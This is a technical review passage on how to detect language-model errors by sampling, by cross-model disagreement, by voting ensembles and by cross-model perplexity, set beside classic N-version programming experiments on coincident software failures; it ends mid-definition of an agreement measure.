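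Ding's results show what can go wrong, but they are a weaker guide to the error rate an operator should expect today. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison of mini and gpt-4.1 with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. Both were right 48% of the time, and gpt-4.1 again gave more consistent answers. That version of gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was no longer at the frontier when Ding published in July 2026. The main study also did not include models trained to reason at length before answering. The Claude models did reason internally, but Ding could not control their temperature.

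### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

Samples may agree on a wrong answer simply because the model gives that answer a high probability. They may also agree more than independent draws from fixed probabilities would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate these two sources of agreement. They call each batch of samples for a question a run. To analyse a run whose majority answer was wrong, they estimated the probability of each answer from other runs on the same question and simulated new runs of independent draws. They then calculated

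φ = average agreement in simulated wrong runs / average agreement in real wrong runs.

If a model has a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong answer on each run, about 90% of independent draws will agree on that answer. If real runs show the same agreement, φ is 1 and the fixed 90% probability is enough to explain it.

In Ding's data, φ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also tested five open-weight models, using the same prompt in every run, and φ was about 1 in all ten combinations of model and question set. The agreement on wrong answers in those models is therefore what independent draws would produce if each model consistently favored certain wrong answers. The calculation can't show what causes that preference, such as a misconception in the training data.

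The remaining agreement in the gpt-4.1 data may have come from the students' different prompts. If one student's prompt usually produced 204 and another's usually produced 210, the answers within each run would agree strongly, but pooling other students' runs would make the preference look weaker. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, their simulations more than accounted for the extra agreement on AIME. They could not tell whether the prompts or the models were responsible, because all the gpt-4.1 runs came from the students and all the open-weight runs used the fixed prompt.

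Changing the form of the question can expose some stable errors that repetition misses. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 GPQA questions and gave each version to the models 50 times. gpt-4.1's majority vote went to the same option text in all three orders, the original and two shuffled ones, on only 56% of questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models chose the last position about 15% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if position did not matter. Some of the agreement between a model's samples therefore came from the options' positions, and an operator who shuffled the options between samples would see disagreement instead. Shuffling does not expose the error when the model prefers the same wrong option wherever it appears.

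## Comparing the answers of different models

If model A gives the same wrong answer in every sample, another model may still answer differently. An operator can therefore give the same questions to a verifier, model B, and flag model A's answer whenever the two answers differ.

### How many errors a second model exposes

Assume for now that each question has one right answer. If A is wrong and B is right, their answers differ and the check flags the error. If both are wrong, which is a coincident failure, the check still flags the error as long as the wrong answers differ. It misses A's error only if B gives the same wrong answer, which is a shared error. So

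recall = 1 − P(B wrong | A wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

A false alarm occurs when A is right and B is wrong. Let a and b be the error rates of A and B, j the share of questions that both get wrong, and m the share of those on which their wrong answers match. Then

recall = 1 − jm/a,

precision = (a − jm) / (a − jm + b − j).

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The 60% figure is realistic for multiple-choice questions, judging by Ding's comparison of Claude models with gpt-4.1. If the two models' errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. The table compares this case with one where both are wrong on 5%.

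| Per 10,000 questions | Both wrong on 1% (independent) | Both wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A's errors that the check flags | 940 | 700 |
| A's errors that it misses | 60 | 300 |
| A's correct answers that it flags | 900 | 500 |
| Recall | 94% | 70% |
| Precision | 51% | 58% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 0.7% | 3.4% |

When the models' errors overlap more, recall falls, but precision rises because B makes fewer mistakes on questions that A gets right. An operator who looks only at the flags would see fewer of them, with a larger share justified, and might conclude that the check had improved even though it was missing five times as many errors.

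When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Two equally accurate models are wrong equally often, so about half the flags on one model's answers are false, even if the models' errors are independent.

A more accurate verifier helps because j can't be larger than b. If B is wrong on only 2% of questions, the check misses at most 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 12% of A's errors, even if A is also wrong on every question B gets wrong.

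### Matching exactly or by meaning

Exact comparison works for short answers in a standard form. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each put its final answer on a separate line. A program then extracted the answer, removed commas, units and final punctuation from numbers, and reduced multiple-choice answers to a letter. This makes "1,200 kg." match "1200". But if one model reads a company's emissions as 1,200 tonnes and another as 1,200 kilotonnes, removing the units would hide a thousandfold difference.

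When models answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they often choose the same answer by chance because there are few wrong options. An arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers, so models rarely give the same one unless they make the same mistake.

For longer answers, the check has to compare meanings. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. A similarity score is 1 when two answers mean the same thing and lower when they differ. From these scores they calculate

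U_within = 1 − (average similarity among A's own answers),

U_total = 1 − (average similarity between A's answers and the ensemble's),

U_between = U_total − U_within.

Suppose A's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the ensemble's. U_within is then 0.05 and U_between is 0.55, so A is consistent but disagrees with the other models. If the averages are instead 0.50 and 0.45, U_within is 0.50 and U_between is only 0.05, so A's answers differ from the ensemble's only slightly more than they differ from one another.

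Hamidieh and colleagues tested the scores on ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and maths. They compared two samples from each of the five models with ten samples from A alone, so that both methods used ten answers. U_total separated wrong from correct answers better than U_within did. U_between was most useful when A's answers agreed with each other. Among the 5% of cases with the lowest U_within, wrong answers had significantly higher U_between than correct ones. Comparing A's answers with another model's can therefore catch some of the consistent errors that repeated sampling misses. However, a larger Llama model graded the answers, and it may have marked some mistakes that it shared with the ensemble as correct.

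In theory, U_between measures how far A is from an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. Nobody has such a model, so the average of the ensemble takes its place. U_between will therefore be close to zero if the other models make the same mistake as A. It will also be close to zero if they are near-copies of A, which is why Hamidieh and colleagues chose models from different companies. They weighted the models equally, which they consider appropriate only when the models are about equally good.

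*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same one. Prompting a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation. In a preliminary test, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 825 utterances that experts had already labeled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was.

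### Voting with abstention

With three or more answers, an operator can take a vote and withhold the answer if too few voters agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, describe such a vote by its number of voters, n, and the number of matching votes it requires, k. If no answer gets k votes, or if the top two tie, the result is "no consensus". They measure three things:

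- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the vote answers correctly.
- Yield is the share of questions that get an answer at all.
- Trust is the share of those answers that are correct, or accuracy divided by yield.

A stricter threshold can only lower accuracy and yield, but it may raise trust. Whether it does depends on how tempting the most common wrong answer is. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the probability of a scattered wrong answer the question's bewilderment, η. Among the remaining answers, the share that go to the most tempting wrong answer is its deceptiveness, δ. Each voter then gives

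- the correct answer with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ),
- the tempting wrong answer with probability (1 − η)δ,
- some other wrong answer with probability η.

The table applies this to five independent voters with η = 0.1, assuming that the scattered answers never form a consensus. When δ is 1/3, each voter has a 60% chance of being right and a 30% chance of giving the tempting wrong answer. When δ is 2/3, these chances are reversed.

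| Votes required | Yield in both cases | Trust if δ = 1/3 | Trust if δ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 85% | 81% | 19% |
| 4 of 5 | 37% | 92% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 97% | 3% |

On the deceptive question, a stricter threshold makes the accepted answers less trustworthy. The yield is the same for both kinds of question, so operators cannot tell from the votes which kind they are facing. Like taking more samples from one model, adding voters does not help. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that if δ is above one half, the best achievable accuracy approaches 0% as the number of voters grows.

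Their experiments still showed large gains. On multiplication problems, 50 copies of Llama 3 70B had a trust of 0.61 with the loosest threshold and 0.88 with stricter ones. On expressions with several operations, trust rose from 0.48 to 0.65. But the voters were copies of one model, so these experiments are another form of repeated sampling. Different models can have different values of δ for the same question, so a vote can succeed on a question that misleads only some of them, but there is no such benefit if the models always make the same mistakes.

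A simple vote also counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's. On four sets of questions about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, Kallem's majority vote was on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three models. A small model trained to weigh the answers, using features such as how similar they were and which model wrote them, was 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model. Training it required questions with known answers. These differences are imprecise because each set had only 200 test questions.

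### Reading one model's answer through another

The verifier can check an answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have B read the question and A's answer in a single pass. At each position, B assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Unlike the cross-model probe, this method needs no labeled answers.

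Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures how unlikely B considers the tokens that A chose. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, …, y_T,

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln p_B(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that model B assigns to the tokens of model A's answer. If B assigns the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.34 and CMP is 2.9. In Gorbett and Jana's example, Llama-3-8B generates an answer that wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, so CMP is high and the check flags the answer.

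Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how unsure B is at each position, whichever token A chose there:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_v p_B(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln p_B(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where v runs over all possible tokens.

Suppose B gives option C of a multiple-choice question a probability of 97% and each of the other three options 1%. CMP is then 1.03 if A answers C and 100 if A gives any other answer. CME is 0.17 in either case, because for a one-token answer it measures only B's uncertainty about the question.

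Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per set of questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of A's own probabilities. They also tried methods that need more computation, using pairs in which B was over 5 percentage points more accurate than A. The table gives the mean AUROC for those pairs.

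| Score | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking B whether A's answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing A's answer with B's own | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from A | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

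Comparing the two models' answers did best on three of the four sets. An exact comparison has only two possible results, so its AUROC is ½ + (recall − false-alarm rate)/2. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore means recall was 80 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. In the worked example with two models, the AUROC would be 0.92 if their errors were independent and 0.82 if both models were wrong on 5% of questions.

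The advantage over CMP was largest in maths, perhaps because B reads A's working before it reaches the final figure. If A makes a mistake halfway through, the wrong figure follows from that working, so B may still assign it a high probability. B does not see A's mistake when it solves the problem itself. Gorbett and Jana did not test this explanation, but CMP did no better on average when they scored only the final figure.

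They recommend CMP and CME mainly because both need little computation. A maths solution in their tests could be 256 tokens long, and reading it in one pass takes much less computation than writing another. This matters less for multiple-choice questions, where B can answer with one token.

Like comparing answers, CMP tends to miss errors that both models make. For one pair of models on MMLU, average CMP was nine times as high when only model A was wrong as in the other cases, which included those where both models were wrong.

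On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no relation between CMP's AUROC and how much more accurate B was than A. They conclude that a different model of the same size is enough to check answers of this kind, but their results don't fully support this. In the two MMLU pairs where the models were almost equally accurate, CMP had an AUROC of only 0.58, and in one of those pairs A's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.72. They also did not test any verifier less accurate than A.

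On trivia with a source text, a more accurate verifier did help. The worst result came from checking Mistral-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which was only 1 point more accurate. CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.30, so the form of the answers may also have contributed.

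### Flags on correct answers

A weak verifier produces many false alarms. Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time and its verifier, model B, is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, flagging disagreements catches 82% of A's errors (recall). But only 23% of the flagged answers are wrong (precision), because B often contradicts correct answers.

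Two correct answers can also differ. An article can have many good summaries, and "How large is Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the American state. If the models give different answers in 5% of the cases where both are right, the check in the independent example raises another 405 false flags per 10,000 questions, and its precision drops from 51% to 42%. Some of these flags are still useful, since an ambiguous question may need clarifying. Hamidieh and colleagues found disagreement between models most informative on tasks with a single correct answer.

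Differences in wording can cause false alarms when the answers mean the same thing. An exact comparison treats "the UK" and "Great Britain" as different answers to a question about where someone lives. CMP can raise a similar false alarm if B gives one name a high probability and the other a low one. Gorbett and Jana report that CME is less sensitive to phrasing. Comparing answers by meaning avoids most of these false alarms but, as with semantic entropy, not all of them.

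### A faulty translation that passed its checks

Correct computer programs often differ in their text, so a tester can run two programs and compare what they do. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the software company EPAM that translated Oracle database programs into code for PostgreSQL, another database system. The agent accepted a translation that passed every available check, such as installing without errors and behaving as expected in generated test scenarios.

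Grynets and colleagues tried a second model to save money. On one unit, a small piece of the program, it disagreed with the model they had been using. They read both versions and found that the original translation, which the agent had accepted, was wrong. They report that this was the first silently wrong translation they found among the accepted ones.

To find out how common such errors were, they ran the original programs on a real Oracle database and treated its results as correct. In the second of two full runs, the agent accepted 114 of 216 units, and 25 of those were wrong or impossible to verify. One accepted translation reported that two collections were unequal when Oracle treated them as equal. Another updated a row that Oracle did not change.

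Grynets and colleagues describe disagreement as a low-effort way to find defects when two models have already done the same task. They regard agreement as weak evidence that a translation is correct, because models share training data and default behavior. Disagreement is a stronger reason to look closer, though both versions may be valid. The case shows that a second model can expose an error that automated tests missed, but it is a single example, and Grynets and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong translations a second model would have exposed or how many correct ones it would have flagged.

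## Coincident failures in independently written programs

EPAM's engineers found their faulty translation because two models happened to have written the same unit. N-version programming creates this duplication deliberately. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without consulting each other, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a vote decides the output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems until language models made programs cheap to write.

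Some systems run only two versions of a program and treat a difference between their outputs as a warning. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed using two versions for differential testing, assuming the output was correct whenever the versions agreed.

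The reliability argument assumes that the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is then

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, so a vote would fail over 300 times less often than a single program. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

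### Some inputs are harder than others

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs whose failures are statistically dependent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this by imagining the whole population of programmers who might have written a program. Let θ(x) be the share of their programs that fail on input x. A program chosen at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use. Two programs chosen independently both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

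P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² would be the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. The variance of θ is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on all others. A random program then fails on 1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1% of inputs, ten times as many, because if one program fails, the input must be a hard one, and the other program has a 10% chance of failing on it instead of 1%.

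This is an average over all the pairs that might have been chosen. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, even though the failures of two programs from the same population usually overlap.

To see how much variation in difficulty between inputs matters for voting, they assumed a population of programs that failed on two inputs in 10,000 on average, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it took seventeen.

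Adding programs can also make a vote less reliable. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program chosen at random has a 60% chance of failing there, while a majority vote fails 65% of the time with three programs and 68% with five. The deceptive questions in the previous section cause the same problem. If no input causes more than half of the programs to fail, voting is on average at least as reliable as using a single program.

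### Methods that make different inputs hard

Two teams using different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities of programs written with methods A and B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

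Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In the example above, suppose the tenth of inputs that is hard for method A doesn't overlap with the tenth that is hard for method B. Programs written with different methods then never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the programs fail together on 0.05% of inputs. This is half the rate for two programs written with the same method, but five times the rate under independence.

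Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. Two programs written by different methods are therefore no more likely to fail together than a same-method pair is on average. The size of any reduction depends on whether the methods change which inputs are hard, and using a different programming language or model may not change that.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

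Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The researchers had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities, and they told the students not to discuss the project.

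Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. All 27 then ran on one million random inputs. Every run produced 241 true-or-false results, and the researchers counted a failure if any of them differed from those of a reference program. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independence would give

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

as the probability that no program fails on a test. With P₁ as the probability that exactly one fails, the expected number of coincident failures in n tests is μ = n(1 − P₀ − P₁). The researchers compared this with the observed number K by calculating

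z = (K − μ) / √(μ(P₀ + P₁)).

On 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. That is about ten times the roughly 126 such tests expected if the programs failed independently, a figure inferred from the reported z value. The z value was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the 97 tests that a program from Irvine failed. If these two programs had failed independently, they would almost certainly never have failed on the same test.

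About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but it failed in borderline cases because the programs compared numbers with limited precision. In another shared fault, students checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

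### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little. They cited a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

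In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the published account of the later experiment gave no failure rates or test of independence. Counting identical faults could not replace such a test, because many coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They also argued that the other experiment's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Their own specification was six pages long and described only what the program should do.

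Their strongest evidence was a separate NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of the same program. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Better development methods might still reduce coincident failures, but the critics had no controlled comparison showing this.

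Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed if most versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, replied that a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson were right about systems that must always produce an output, since a vote with no majority leaves them without one. But Joseph's distinction matters for a check that only has to warn someone, because two different wrong answers still raise a flag. Counts of coincident failures therefore set an upper limit on the number of errors that a comparison would miss.

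Knight and Leveson claimed only to have rejected independence for one small program. However, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for highly reliable systems. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion. By the 3/n rule, showing that the joint failure rate is this low would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

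### The same specification, given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models in five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model received the original specification and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random ones. The researchers combined these 48 versions into every possible group of three and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three failed the same test.

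The table compares the two experiments. The number of coincident failures expected in 1986, the average for the students' voting triples, and the last row are calculated from published figures.

| Result in one million tests | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
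| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115.36 |
| Average failures of a single version | 702 | 387.44 |
| Average failures of a voting triple | about 37 | 130.99 |
| Average for a triple under independence | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students' did, but voting helped them less. Voting removed about 95% of failures in the students' programs in 1986 and 66% in the agents' programs in 2026.

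Ron and colleagues emphasise that 11,844 of the 17,296 triples had no failures. But 10,296 triples contained at least two of the 27 flawless versions, which would outvote the third whatever it did. In the other 7,000 triples, the result depended on whether the versions failed together, and only 1,548 (22%) had no failures.

The average is also misleading because one version failed 10,469 times, accounting for 56% of all single-version failures. The other versions nearly always outvoted it. Without that version, single versions would average 173 failures, and the published totals imply that triples would average between 112 and 140. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against faults that several programs shared.

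Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

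Changing the language or the agent often did not change which tests a version failed. The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same tests. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the versions came from different agents. However, all 11 admitted versions from Codex failed no tests, so an operator who knew this could have done better than the average vote by using any one of them.

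The experiment used a single specification and only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so another run could give different counts. Ron and colleagues also note that the models' training data overlap.

### Twelve models on contest problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and ran them on ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases per problem, such as the largest allowed input.

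If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests and their failures are independent, they share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected under independence, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The edge-case figure may be higher partly because there were more edge-case tests, which made overlap easier to detect.

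To measure what this overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated the share of the possible gain that voting achieved:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs. A program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. R_vote is the reliability of the programs' majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability that vote would have if the programs failed independently.

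| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three programs | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Using different models helped most, while different prompts made little difference. This suggests that rewording a prompt is a poor substitute for using a second model.

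Some pairs of models worked much better together than others. Votes among five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved the largest share of the possible gain, 0.69. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Adding a weaker model can introduce more failures than it corrects, even when its mistakes are fairly different from the stronger model's. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, and stronger models in their sample had more distinct failures, so the size of the effect may differ in newer systems.

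### Why programs fail together

An ambiguous specification can lead separate teams to the same misreading. According to Ron and colleagues, the anti-missile specification was still ambiguous after its revision because it did not state whether programs should compare an angle directly or through its complement. These methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in close cases with limited precision. Some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason.

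But ambiguity seems to have caused only a small part of the overlap in these experiments. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the mistake about circles was a mathematical error. Knight and Leveson thought none of their shared faults came from the specification. The contest problems in the 2026 study were also precise, and the programs still failed together.

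Hard cases are a better explanation for coincident failures. Many programs for one contest problem checked possibilities one at a time when a direct formula existed, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the input, so mixing models can reduce coincident failures.

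Programs can also share a misconception but fail on different tests. For a problem about whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure. Most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of where the values were. Comparing the programs' outputs could catch some of these errors because the programs did not always fail together, but a developer who took the 16 patterns for 16 separate faults would overestimate the programs' diversity.

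Testing may leave shared faults behind. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may find one programmer's slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share. Test writers may have the same misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

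Nogueira and colleagues cannot separate such shared misconceptions from ordinary variation in difficulty, because their calculation treats all tests within a category as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that this variation would make failures overlap even if the models had learned from entirely separate data. The cause of the overlap matters to someone trying to make models more diverse, but an operator comparing their outputs misses the same errors whatever the cause.

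### Redundancy without independence

A vote can be useful even if programs fail together far more often than independence implies. In the earlier example, where 10% of programs fail on a tenth of inputs, a vote among three fails on 0.28% of inputs. That is over nine times the 0.03% expected under independence, but well below the 1% for a single program.

Comparing two programs can catch most failures even when the programs do not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed an average of 702 times in a million tests. Two randomly chosen versions failed together on about 13 of those tests, compared with 0.4 under independence, so a comparison would have missed at most 2% of a single version's failures. The independence assumption underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30. That error would invalidate a calculation that a system fails once in a billion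 uses, but a check with 98% recall is still very good.

The failures of the agents' programs overlapped more. The number of tests on which a vote among three versions fails is one to three times the average number on which two of those versions fail together. The published averages therefore imply that two random versions failed together on 44 to 131 tests in a million, or 11% to 34% of a single version's average of 387 failures. Comparing two versions' outputs might have missed up to about a third of a version's failures. As with the recall formula for two models, the exact share depends on how often the wrong outputs matched.

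Even identical copies of a program can help if they run under slightly different conditions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software and survived 82% of failures caused by software, because many faults appeared only in particular states that the two machines did not reach at the same time. In another experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs that had made the anti-missile programs fail. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question works on a similar principle.

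Evidence from real systems is limited. By 2001, according to Littlewood and colleagues, several safety-critical systems with diverse programs had no reported catastrophic failures due to software design faults. Versions had disagreed in use, but some disagreements may have come from hardware faults or slight differences between correct programs. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers find errors in the requirements, and separately written programs would all reproduce those errors.

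## How often language models share the same mistake

Comparing two models' answers misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. The experiments with independently written programs mostly measured how often programs failed on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Researchers have since also measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using thousands of questions with known answers.

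### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. If models chose at random among the wrong options, two of them would match with probability 1/(n − 1) on a question with n options.

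| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches if wrong choices were random | Measured matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 33.3% | 60% |

On questions that both models got wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM chose the same wrong option more often than they would have by chance. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, probably because Meta built one on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. The two were wrong together on about 22% of all questions, and comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors.

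They then used a regression to see which pairs matched most. With other factors held equal, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also match more often than two average models, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on HELM. A more accurate verifier makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to match the first model's.

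### Similarity beyond accuracy

Accurate models often agree because they are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that subtracts this expected agreement.

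Suppose two models assign probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o) to each option o of a question. If each model drew its answer from those probabilities, the chance that the two would match is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over the options. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average of this sum over all questions. The agreement expected of independent models is

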